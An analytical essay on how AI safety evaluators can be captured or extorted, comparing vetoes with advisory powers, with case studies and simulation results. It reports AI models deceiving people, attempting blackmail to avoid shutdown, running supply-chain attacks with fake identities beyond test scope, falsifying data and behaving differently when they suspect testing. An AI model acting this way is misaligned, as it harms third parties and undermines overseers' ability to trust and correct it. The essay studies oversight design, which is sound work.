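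Extortion can even stop good projects. *Strategic analysis of petty corruption* (Lambert-Mogiliansky, Majumdar and Radner, 2005) models entrepreneurs who need approval from two or more officials in a fixed order. Only the entrepreneur knows what the project is worth, and each official names a price without seeing what the others have charged. If the officials deal with only one entrepreneur, no project gets through.

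Suppose projects are worth anything between 0 and 1 and entrepreneurs expect each of two officials to ask for 0.3. Only those with projects worth at least 0.6 will apply. The second official knows this and can ask for 0.6 without losing anyone, because applicants have already paid the first official. Entrepreneurs who foresee the higher price will apply only if their project is worth at least 0.9, so the second official can ask for 0.9. The two payments would then total 1.2, which is more than any project is worth, so entrepreneurs who foresee this will not apply.

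Officials who deal with a long series of entrepreneurs can avoid this collapse. If they are patient enough, they keep their demands moderate, because a greedy official would scare off later applicants and reduce everyone's future income. Many levels of bribery can persist in the model, so the effect of a reform depends on the level already in place. Rotation, for instance, makes officials care less about the future. This reduces the harm if they had been extracting as much as they could, but increases it if patience had kept their demands low. Replacing several officials with one can also either reduce or increase the harm.

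In the same model, officials can also approve projects that don't meet the requirements. Lambert-Mogiliansky, Majumdar and Radner's *Petty corruption* (2008) allows them to charge different bribes for qualified and unqualified projects. The three economists reported in 2005 that when officials extract the most they can, no entrepreneur meets the requirements, because doing so costs money that the entrepreneur and the officials could share instead. By this reasoning, corrupt evaluators and an AI developer would both gain if the developer skipped expensive safety work.

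The assumptions behind the collapse fit AI evaluators poorly. Anyone who demanded payment from OpenAI or Anthropic would face a company with lawyers, easy access to the press and a good idea of what other evaluators charge. Extortion is more likely to look respectable. An evaluator might insist on another paid round of tests, or hold out for access it needs for its own research. An outsider would struggle to tell these demands from honest caution.

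Rewards for bad news, which Tirole's model recommends, make the problem worse. An evaluator who earns 68 for reporting a danger can threaten to report one that doesn't exist. Mishra sees a basic conflict between preventing collusion and preventing extortion. The conflict is much milder if evaluators can hide evidence but not invent it. A record of a model breaking out of its test environment is fairly hard to fake, because others can repeat the test. A judgement that the evidence for safety is too weak is much easier to abuse. A veto could require evidence that a second evaluator can reproduce, but then an honest evaluator couldn't block a release on the grounds that the developer had shown it too little.

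The choice of bargaining power is harder, because evaluators who can claim half of every gain are expensive to capture but can also take most of what a safe release is worth. At the share found in Aceh, two evaluators could extort less than 1 from the safe developer, but capturing them would be cheap. A law that strengthened evaluators would therefore also need to raise *d* through penalties for false reports in either direction.

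### Waiting for a lenient evaluator

In a rotating pool, unlike a chain of vetoes, one evaluator decides on each release, so the developer needs to capture only that one and payments don't build up. In the example, the developer keeps 34 if that evaluator's *d* is 12. If the current evaluator is incorruptible, the developer can wait for the next draw.

Suppose each rotation costs the developer 5 in delay, and a share *s* of the pool is incorruptible. On average it takes 1/(1 − *s*) rotations to reach an evaluator it can capture, so waiting pays as long as

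34 > 5/(1 − *s*).

The developer does better to wait than to give up as long as *s*, the share of incorruptible evaluators in the pool, is below about 85 per cent. At 50 per cent, it expects to wait two rotations and gain 24. At 80 per cent, it expects to wait five rotations and gain 9. At 90 per cent, it would expect to wait ten rotations and is better off giving up. The unsafe model can therefore eventually get through even when most of the evaluators are honest.

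The cost of delay depends on how the rotation works. If a new evaluator arrives once a year, the developer must hold back a finished model for months while rivals catch up, which may well cost more than 34. But a corruptible annual evaluator decides on a whole year of releases. If the developer gets a new evaluator each time it resubmits the model, it may have to wait only a couple of weeks. At a delay cost of 17 per rotation, waiting would no longer be worthwhile once half the pool was incorruptible.

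A better solution is to make a rejection binding on the next evaluator until the developer has fixed the problem. The developer then gains nothing by waiting for a new evaluator, and if half the pool is incorruptible, it has one chance in two of getting an unsafe model through. With three evaluators drawn independently, each with a veto, all three would be corruptible only one time in eight. The rejection also has to apply to later versions of the model, or the developer could make a small change and call it a new release.

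However, binding rejections give more power to an evaluator who is mistaken or extortionate, so the developer needs a way to appeal. If a newly drawn evaluator hears the appeal, it amounts to another rotation. The appeal could be limited to whether the evidence in the first report holds up, with the first evaluator allowed to respond. The developer would then have to show what was wrong with the rejection instead of looking for someone who interprets the same results more favorably.

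### Majority votes and isolated evaluators

A regulator might let a majority of a panel decide, to guard against one unreasonable evaluator. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) shows that this can make capture very cheap. An outsider who can see how panel members vote promises each of them a large reward for voting as the outsider wants if that vote is decisive, and a tiny one if it isn't. They all then vote as the outsider wants, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider pays only the tiny rewards.

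The trick works in Dal Bó's model because voters care only about the outcome, so casting a vote that doesn't change it does them no harm. An evaluator who signs a false report, however, faces the penalties and damage to reputation included in *d* even if the others would have approved the release anyway.

Suppose that an evaluator who approves an unsafe model suffers a loss of 12, of which 9 comes from not wanting the model released and 3 from filing a false report. On a panel of three that decides by majority, the developer offers each evaluator 13 for an approval that proves decisive and 4 for one that doesn't. Approving then leaves each evaluator 1 better off whatever the other two do, so all three approve. No single approval is decisive, and the developer pays 12 in total. Buying two votes outright at 13 each would have cost 26. If every evaluator has a veto, the scheme saves nothing,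 because each approval is decisive when the others approve, and the developer has to pay 39.

Signed, public reports limit the saving by making more of *d* personal. A secret ballot would stop the developer from checking who had kept a bargain, but it would protect lenient evaluators from criticism. Signed reports seem better for small panels in a field where everyone knows everyone, since the developer could often guess how people had voted anyway.

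Developers may not even need a majority. In *Contracts and Externalities* (2006), Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray modelled a buyer who signs contracts with a group of people, each of whose alternatives get worse as more of the others sign. The buyer first makes good offers to several people at once, then signs the rest one by one on terms close to the worst alternative any of them could face. This happens even though the people can coordinate. If the buyer can return to those who refuse, they may delay signing, but not forever.

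Suppose only two evaluators, A and B, have yet to sign a contract that lets a developer approve their reports. Independence is worth 20 to each if both refuse, but only 10 to an evaluator who refuses alone, because the developer can then ignore that evaluator. If A refuses, the developer can offer B slightly more than 20, leaving A alone with 10. Knowing this, A signs for a little more than 10. B is now alone, so B signs for the same price, although both would have been better off if neither had signed.

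In the chain of vetoes, later evaluators cost the developer more because it needs all of them, but here they cost less because it can do without the last few. AI evaluators currently have no vetoes, so their situation is much closer to this one. OpenAI negotiated separately with each of its four assessors, though that doesn't mean it played them off against each other. Evaluators could coordinate on the AEF-1 standard, but an evaluator that refuses poor terms still loses access while the others continue. A public fund for evaluators that had turned down such terms would reduce what they lose by refusing alone. In the example, if the fund raised the value of independence for a lone evaluator from 10 to 20, A would have no reason to sign for less than B.

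## Evaluators who cannot block a release

No AI evaluator has the kind of veto that the chain of approvals depends on. Without it, evaluators are less able to stop a dangerous release, but developers also have less to gain by corrupting them, so it isn't clear that a veto would make the public safer.

### Who decides on a release

Developers still make the final decision after testing, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. Three years earlier, Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) described the same arrangement, in which evaluators make only non-binding recommendations.

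It is often unclear who can stop a release even within a company. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores depend partly on judgement and measure written policies, so actual practice may be better or worse.

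OpenAI has tests that can block the use of a model, but it runs them itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company's internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing. It also introduced tests of the model's behaviour that could block its internal use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. These restrictions were serious, but OpenAI could lift them or change the tests without asking anyone outside the company.

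### Comparing advice with a veto

A comparison with invented numbers shows what a veto would change. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious danger in a model whose release is worth *V* to the developer. An adverse report would cost the developer *R* in lost customers, bad publicity and attention from regulators.

If the evaluator has a veto, the developer can't release the model without a clean report, so a clean report is worth *V*, the value of the release. If the evaluator is advisory, the developer can release the model without one and lose *R*, or give up the release and lose *V*. It will choose the smaller loss, so a clean report is worth the smaller of *V* and *R*. The developer can capture the evaluator whenever a clean report is worth more than *d*, the evaluator's cost of misreporting.

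With a *V* of 80, the outcomes are:

| Cost of misreporting (*d*) | Cost of an adverse report (*R*) | Advisory evaluator | Evaluator with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | Honest; release with a warning | Captured; release without a warning |
| 25 | 50 | Captured; release without a warning | Captured; release without a warning |
| 90 | 20 or 50 | Honest; release with a warning | Honest; no release |
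| 90 | 100 | Honest; the developer gives up the release | Honest; no release |

In the first row, the veto does harm. The developer would pay an advisory evaluator at most 20 for a clean report, which is too little to offset a *d* of 25. It would pay an evaluator with a veto up to 80, which is enough, so the public loses the warning. In the third row, the veto helps, because the evaluator is honest either way and advice alone doesn't stop the release. Removing a veto therefore reduces both the developer's incentive to capture an evaluator and the benefit of an honest one.

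When *R* is smaller than *V*, a veto makes matters worse if the evaluator's *d* is between *R* and *V*, and better if *d* is above *V*. If *d* is below *R*, the evaluator is captured with or without a veto. When *R* is larger than *V*, a veto changes nothing, because an honest adverse report is already enough to make the developer give up.

A regulator would rarely know an evaluator's *d*, but it could still estimate whether a veto would reduce expected harm. Suppose a dangerous release does 100 units of harm without a warning, and 60 with one because people can protect themselves. A veto then adds 40 units of harm when *d* is between *R* and *V*, and prevents 60 when *d* is above *V*. Leaving aside the evaluators who are captured either way, the veto reduces expected harm if more than 40 per cent of the rest have a *d* above *V*. This threshold is the share of the harm that a warning would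 prevent, so it would fall to 10 per cent if a warning prevented only a tenth of the harm.

Vetoes are therefore most useful against dangers that people can't avoid even when warned. A company that reads that a model leaks data can choose another model, but a maintainer of free software used by thousands of companies can't choose which AI agents other people send to attack it. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that a maintainer who reviews an agent's contribution will probably not see the agent's original task or its reasoning.

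Honest evaluators also make mistakes, and those mistakes do more harm when the evaluator has a veto. In the first row of the table, the developer loses 20 if an evaluator mistakenly warns about a safe model, but would lose 80 if the evaluator mistakenly vetoed it.

### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the evaluator Apollo Research advised in 2025 against deploying an early snapshot of the model, either inside or outside the company, because it deceived people so often when deception helped it achieve its goals. Anthropic wrote that its own tests had found much the same. It linked the behaviour to the snapshot's excessive obedience to instructions, which it said it had since largely corrected, and released a later version on 22 May.

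That version also had problems. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the card's finding of "concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions", including attempts to blackmail people the model believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic concluded that these were not major new risks and added stricter security measures. Newman and colleagues object to leaving this judgement to private companies alone, and want government, academia and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds for a release.

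Anthropic didn't release the snapshot that Apollo advised against releasing, but it would probably have kept working on the model without that advice. Developers routinely keep training early snapshots, and Anthropic already knew about the problem from its own tests. Anthropic also didn't simply overrule Apollo, because the advice concerned a version that Anthropic replaced. To measure Apollo's influence, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic had planned before it received the advice and what it changed afterwards.

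The case shows that a developer was willing to publish an evaluator's harshest conclusion in its own safety report, but not how often developers do this, because the public doesn't hear about advice that a developer leaves out.

A veto would have made the most difference after Apollo gave its advice. If release had required Apollo's approval, Apollo would have had to test the corrected model and agree that the problem was gone. Instead, readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's assurance that later training had fixed the problem Apollo had found.

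### The UK institute and GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything that Astra touched, so it couldn't harm any real system. Astra tried to attack software outside the exercise through a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in a product that others build on. It invented identities to deceive developers and made useful contributions to win their trust before submitting the harmful code.

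OpenAI included these results in Astra's system card on 3 September, the day the rollout began. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after only automated replies, including some that it recognised as automated.

AISI published its own account on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that by then AISI had compared Astra with older models. With OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking switched off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the September figures may come from a different version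 of the test.

AISI's comparison with Sol matters because OpenAI used its own comparison of the two models to justify releasing Astra. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The card acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but says OpenAI was confident in deploying it because it is more likely to respect safety restrictions. The card's section on AISI's results gives no figure for Sol, so anyone assessing OpenAI's argument on the day of release lacked the outside evidence that most directly challenged it. It is unclear whether AISI had run its comparison by then.

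Both comparisons could be right. OpenAI mostly tested ordinary programming work, while AISI put the model in a situation where honest attempts kept failing. AISI also warned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. Other models have wrongly assumed the same in real incidents. OpenAI could also point to the filters that AISI had switched off. Releasing Astra shows only that the company valued the release more than whatever it stood to lose from the findings, which doesn't prove that it ignored them.

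It is even harder to tell whether AISI changed anything at OpenAI. The card's section on the findings lists their limitations but no measures that OpenAI took in response. OpenAI did extend its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of Astra, but according to the card, it did so because of its own experience with the model. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The card's change log gives no reason for the addition.

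OpenAI later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked this to the behaviour AISI had found, but The Wall Street Journal attributed the decision to OpenAI's internal tests. The newspaper published its report on the same day as AISI's post, so the post can't have caused the decision, though AISI's earlier results may have contributed to it.

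The findings probably also harmed OpenAI less than they might have. As Gooding noted, OpenAI left them out of the launch announcement. It reported instead that, in one of its own tests, Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had. Few customers will see a finding deep inside a long technical document, even though it is public. *R* in the comparison therefore depends on where the warning appears as well as on how bad it is.

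A similar delay followed in the autumn. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release but published its findings about two weeks afterwards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the model broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. A typical run cost $168. AISI stressed that the network had no human defenders and that the model's safeguards were off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments and disconnect systems that don't need to be online. This advice would have been more useful two weeks earlier, but such advice can reduce the harm from a release that nobody stops.

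### Evaluations without consequences

Some critics think that evaluators who can't stop a release do more harm than good. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations make sense only if the law forbids developers from deploying dangerous models. Without such a law, it says, evaluators test companies' products for free and help their public relations, while taking money and talent away from the campaign for regulation. The writer believes, from impression rather than a survey, that no outside evaluation has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model. Neither Claude Opus 4 nor Astra clearly refutes this.

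Apollo had conceded much of this in 2023. It wrote that evaluations have little point if nothing follows from them, and warned that developers might use evaluators to appear responsible or to protect themselves legally after an accident. It wanted regulators to choose the evaluators and enforce safety standards on their advice. Apollo and its critic agree that enforcement is needed but disagree about whether evaluations should wait for it.

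In replies to the essay, several readers defended evaluators who cannot block a release. The European Union and several American states now have laws on advanced AI, and one reader credited evaluators with helping to get them passed. Lawmakers also find it easier to require a test that already works than to invent one, and an organisation that has spent years testing models voluntarily can start enforcing a rule on the day it takes effect. On this view, the evaluators are building the part of a regulatory system that takes longest to develop.

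The essay's weakest claim is that evaluations crowd out regulation, because it gives no evidence that the same donors and researchers would otherwise have campaigned for new laws. The essay also recommends ControlAI to donors as a better use of their money. The objection that evaluators lend credibility to developers is stronger. A developer can tell customers that outsiders have tested its model, and few customers will check how long the test took or what it covered.

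A developer also has more reason to capture an evaluator that outsiders trust. Suppose a clean report from a respected organisation attracts customers worth another 10 to the developer. With an *R* of 20, the report is worth 30 in total, enough to capture the advisory evaluator whose *d* is 25. An evaluator with a good reputation has more to lose from a false report, so its *d* should also be higher. But its reputation protects it from capture only if outsiders have a realistic chance of discovering that the report is false.

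The essay's other main argument is that developers should have to prove their work is safe before they continue. Evaluators now look for evidence that a model is dangerous, and the developer can carry on if they find none. One reply was that the law normally puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new restriction, so the public first has to persuade legislators to reverse that burden.

Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning for only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in other samples Astra often remarked that it was being tested, and at its highest effort setting it did so in about half of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI didn't need Apollo's approval, so it could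 release Astra despite the inconclusive result. If OpenAI had needed positive evidence from Apollo, the same result would have blocked the release, and OpenAI would have had a good reason to give Apollo more time.

If evaluators must prove that a model is dangerous before they can veto its release, the developer benefits from giving them little time and access. Requiring their approval before release reverses this incentive, because poor access then hurts the developer.

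### A veto in private hands

A veto would put small evaluators under enormous pressure. If a release earned a developer a hypothetical $10 million a day, a week's delay would cost it $70 million, about as much as METR's donors pledged in six months. The developer could afford years of lawsuits and lobbying to avoid that loss.

Threats work much like side payments. Suppose the developer can credibly threaten to sue an evaluator that blocks the release, and the lawsuit would cost the evaluator 20. Filing a false report would then leave an evaluator with a *d* of 90 only 70 worse off than blocking the release, so a release worth 80 is enough to capture it. An advisory evaluator facing the same threat would stay honest at an *R* of 50. Apollo wrote in 2023 that evaluators might need money for legal disputes with developers.

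People harmed by a model may also sue the evaluator that approved it, particularly if the developer blames the evaluator. This liability raises *d* and so discourages false approvals, but it also falls on honest evaluators who miss something in a field where tests are unreliable. A careful nonprofit might refuse to approve anything or decline the work, leaving it to firms that are less cautious or better insured. A law could reduce this problem by protecting evaluators who act in good faith and penalising only those who knowingly approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

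It is also unclear who would hold the evaluators to account. Even AISI, a government body, has had a serious accident. It disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An evaluator independent of developers can still make bad decisions, and a private one with a veto would not answer to voters or to the people its decisions affect.

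A developer could also grant an evaluator a veto by contract. This veto would be weaker than it sounds, because the developer would choose the evaluator and could decline to renew the contract after a refusal. Promising the veto in the developer's safety framework would be a little firmer. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but only up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial compared with the value of a major release.

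### Powers between advice and a veto

Evaluators who can't block a release could still have powers that make ignoring an adverse report worse for the developer. Each of these powers also makes a clean report more valuable to the developer. The table compares some of them, again with invented numbers, for a *V* of 80 and an *R* of 20.

| Evaluator's power | Value of a clean report to the developer | Evaluator with a *d* of 25 | Evaluator with a *d* of 40 |
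|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 20 | Honest | Honest |
| Demand a written answer, which costs the developer 2 | 22 | Honest | Honest |
| Delay the release, which costs 10 | 30 | Captured | Honest |
| Publish prominently, which raises *R* to 35 | 35 | Captured | Honest |
| Refer the case to a regulator that blocks one release in four | 35 | Captured | Honest |
| Veto | 80 | Captured | Captured |

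An evaluator stays honest only while its power costs the developer less than *d*. A regulator should therefore raise *d* before it adds powers. In the example, raising *d* from 25 to 40 makes every power except the veto safe to grant.

A right to delay a release would address the shortage of time only if evaluators also had access to the model during the delay. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow down, and Apollo still got only three days with the model. A better rule would start the delay when the evaluator receives a working version of the model and the documents it needs. The total delay should also be limited, or an evaluator could veto the release by renewing the delay indefinitely. Delaying a release does not reduce risks from the model's use inside the company, which may continue in the meantime.

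Mandatory publication would have helped readers of Astra's system card most if AISI could have published its full findings by the day of release. Contracts can prevent this. The Indian Express reported that Reuters had seen one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A rule could require developers to link to the evaluator's own report, or its summary, wherever they advertise the model's safety. But publication will have little effect if customers don't care about the danger because it mainly threatens other people.

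The right to a written answer is the least demanding of these powers. Before release, the developer would have to say which findings it accepted, what it had changed and why it rejected the rest, and name the person who made the decision. Anthropic would have had to say whether Apollo's advice on the early version of Claude Opus 4 changed its plans. OpenAI could have had to explain how AISI's findings on Astra fitted with the company's claim that the model respects restrictions. A company could still reply with empty phrases, so the evaluator should be able to publish a response.

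Referral comes closest to what Apollo proposed in 2023. The evaluator reports a danger to a regulator, which decides whether to stop the release. This leaves the final decision with a public body and gives the developer less reason to sue the evaluator. However, if the regulator hears about dangers only from that evaluator, the developer can still prevent a block by capturing the evaluator. If several evaluators had overlapping access and could refer the same problem, a clean report from any one of them would be less useful to the developer.

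The regulator would also need the expertise to judge a referral and the legal power to act on it before the model is released. AISI shared its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra with the British prime minister before publishing them, but the model had been on sale for about two weeks by the time he spoke publicly about keeping AI under human control.

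## Simulated markets for AI evaluation

The bargaining models above describe factories, tax offices and roadside checkpoints. Since 2024, a few researchers have modelled AI evaluation directly. They mostly leave out bribery and study other ways evaluators can fail, such as not investing in good tests, selling services to the developers they score, or using the same tests for too long.

### Paying evaluators to stay vigilant

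Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled a market of 50 AI companies and 50 private evaluators, whom they call auditors. In the model, a government requires every company to work with an evaluator and can pay the evaluators, but it can't tell good evaluators from poor ones.

Each evaluator first decides whether to invest in tests for the newest systems. In the main runs, a good evaluator, meaning one that invests, catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and a poor one never does. Without government money, the investment leaves a good evaluator 1 unit worse off than a poor one.

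The companies compete to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. A company caught skipping safety work must slow to half the speed of a safe one, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. Companies can see how good their evaluator is before they choose whether to do so.

In one of the paper's examples, the prize is worth 100 per period, safety costs 1, an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. With the extra speed counted in the unsafe company's gains, a company can expect roughly the following:

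| Evaluator | Company's choice | If its rival is safe | If its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Poor | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| Good | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| Good | Unsafe | 44 | 25 |

Under a poor evaluator, a company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe. A good evaluator makes safety the better choice. Bova et al. use "dilemma zone" for the range of disaster risks in which companies cut corners against their common interest. At this speed advantage, the zone runs from about 33 to about 78 per cent. Below it, the gains from speed outweigh the danger, and above it, companies are careful even without an evaluator.

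The government can pay evaluators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Alternatively, it can pay all of them and take the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, evaluators earn:

| How companies behave | Bounty: good evaluator | Bounty: poor evaluator | Refundable payment: good evaluator | Refundable payment: poor evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
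| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Strategies spread by imitation. A company or evaluator compares itself with a random peer and copies that peer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*β*Δ)), where Δ is how much better the peer is doing and *β* is how strongly success attracts imitators. Bova et al. set *β* so that a player is about 90 per cent likely to copy a peer who is one standard deviation better off. Very rarely, a player tries a new strategy at random. Bova et al. calculated the share of time the market spends in each combination of strategies in the long run.

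Under the bounty, evaluators stop investing and companies in the dilemma zone remain unsafe. A bounty of 1.2 earned 60 per cent of the time is worth 0.72 on average, which doesn't cover the investment. A bounty above 1.67 would cover it while companies were unsafe, but companies would notice the better evaluators and act safely, so evaluators would have no unsafe behaviour to catch. Tirole's model also rewards evidence of faults, but it treats the supervisor's ability to find them as given.

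The refundable payment works if it exceeds the cost of the investment, which is 1 here. Good evaluation then spreads, because companies that are safe only under a good evaluator make it profitable. But once companies are safe whichever evaluator they have, a poor evaluator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so some evaluators become complacent and unsafe companies return. Mixing the schemes is also risky. The arrangement broke down completely with 20 per cent of the money in bounties, though it was only slightly weaker with 10 per cent.

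If the payment is much larger, evaluators invest even where the risk is low, which slows down companies that society would prefer to move fast. Bova et al. found that a government regulator with the same detection rate deterred all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but caused far more of this unnecessary slowing. However, their basic model counts only the companies' combined gains as social welfare. When Bova et al. added large harms to outsiders, unnecessary slowing mattered much less.

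The result depends on the government finding out later which unsafe companies an evaluator missed. If it discovers only a share *m* of the misses, a poor evaluator keeps its payment more often, so the payment has to exceed 1/*m* to make investing worthwhile. If the government discovers one miss in four, it has to pay more than 4 instead of more than 1. A company that hid a failure during training might never be found out, so the scheme could be expensive for frontier AI. Reducing the number of companies from 50 to 10 also weakened the scheme, which matters because only a handful compete at the frontier of AI. Reducing the number of evaluators to 10 had no effect.

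Bova et al. did not model capture, but they acknowledge that a large enough prize could let companies outbid the government. In the example, a company facing a safe rival gains 11 by being unsafe if its evaluator stays silent, while the evaluator loses at most the payment of 1.2. If both amounts are in the same units, the company could cover the evaluator's loss and keep most of its gain. Bova et al. argue that many evaluators with overlapping duties would be harder to corrupt than one regulator, but they did not test this.

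The model does not include evaluator rotation or require an evaluator to approve a release. The closest thing to a veto is a variant that bars unsafe companies from AI development once they are caught. Bova et al. consider this implausible for companies as powerful as the leading developers.

### An evaluator that sells extra attempts

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which the evaluator earns money from the companies it scores. The simulation covers 40 monthly rounds and includes six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, investors, a news outlet and 51 groups of consumers. In one mode, the developers, investors and regulator follow fixed rules. In the other, large language models make their decisions.

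Each developer has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each test and each group of consumers gives these abilities different weights. The main measure is a developer's published score on a test minus the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match that test. A positive value means that the score overstates their satisfaction.

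The simulated test of clinical reasoning gives knowledge 65 per cent of the weight and safety 8 per cent, while healthcare workers give them 28 and 48 per cent. A developer with the starting abilities of Orion Labs, which stands in for OpenAI, would score about 0.49 on the test, but healthcare workers' satisfaction would be 0.46. The gap for that group is about 0.04. This gap measures how well a score predicts usefulness, so a model that satisfied its users but had a hidden dangerous ability could have no gap.

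Dave and colleagues simulated capture by making the evaluator a company that takes fees from developers and money from investors. Developers could pay for up to ten attempts at a test per round, and only the best counted. Paying developers also got early information about new tests, which moved their beliefs about the hidden scoring weights 70 per cent of the way towards the true values. Some developers had extra money for this from a parent company or backer.

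If scores vary randomly around a model's true ability, the best of ten attempts will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Published scores never fall in the simulation, so a lucky result stays. Meta did something similar before it released Llama 4, when it privately tested 27 model variants on the ranking site Chatbot Arena.

In the two runs with language models, selling attempts and early information widened the average gap by 0.011 and 0.008. Apex AI, the stand-in for Anthropic, gained about 8 percentage points of market share while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by about 2 points. Dave and colleagues attribute the gain to its ability to use the extra attempts, since it was not rewarded for being safer.

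Market concentration, measured as the sum of the companies' squared market shares, rose by 0.041 on average in 30 runs with fixed rules but fell by 0.029 in the two runs with language models. The rise could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.20), and two runs are too few to establish the fall. Dave and colleagues do not claim to have established either effect, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions about real markets.

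Even the wider gap is weak evidence, because counting only the best attempt makes it likely from the start. The researchers also removed the usual three-round delay in reporting scores, to show the mechanism at its most extreme, and chose the 70 per cent figure partly to make its effect visible. The simulation is more useful for showing that a developer can benefit from an evaluator's business model without anyone falsifying a score. A safety evaluator would have the same problem if a developer let it test ten versions of a model and published only the best result. Readers could allow for this if they were told how many versions had been tested.

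The simulation can't show whether rotation would help, because it has only one evaluator. Dave and colleagues list competing evaluators and evaluators' reputations among their omissions. The regulator can commission audits and impose penalties, but its audits are advisory and cannot block a model.

### Tests that wear out

Even an evaluator that takes no money can lose influence as developers get to know its tests. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, modelled this mathematically. Their evaluator is honest and wants developers to improve at everything that matters to society, but it knows only some of the relevant tasks. The developer wants a high score and may know of tasks the evaluator has missed.

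A developer trains more broadly when the evaluator reveals less about its tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those and has no reason to work on others. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. That can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, as long as the developer doesn't know the evaluator is unaware of them.

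A single task gives a very noisy score, however. Using *k* tasks divides the variance by about *k*, but the developer also sees *k* tasks per round and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to ask. After *t* rounds, the upper limit on society's loss is proportional to *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks, this fraction grows as follows:

| Rounds | 4 tasks per round | 16 tasks per round |
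|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 9% | 29% |
| 50 | 33% | 67% |

These percentages show how fast the protection can wear off, and are not forecasts of the loss. The limit is also loose, because it exceeds the largest loss possible in the model once the fraction passes a quarter.

The developer has learned which kinds of questions to expect, so new questions of the same kind don't solve the problem. The evaluator has to find gaps in the test's coverage, for instance through user complaints, and add tasks that fill them. If it corrects a share *ρ* of the test in each round, the test's original bias is multiplied by (1 − *ρ*) per round. At a *ρ* of 0.1, about a third of that bias is left after ten rounds, plus some error from imperfect corrections.

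Truong and colleagues tried this on tasks derived from MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, using the results of 48 AI models. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and let the evaluator see only tasks that used four of them. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With corrections, it rose and then fell. But the developer was simulated, and real evaluators may struggle to add tasks fast enough. HELM, a collection of AI tests, added only about 20 in five years.

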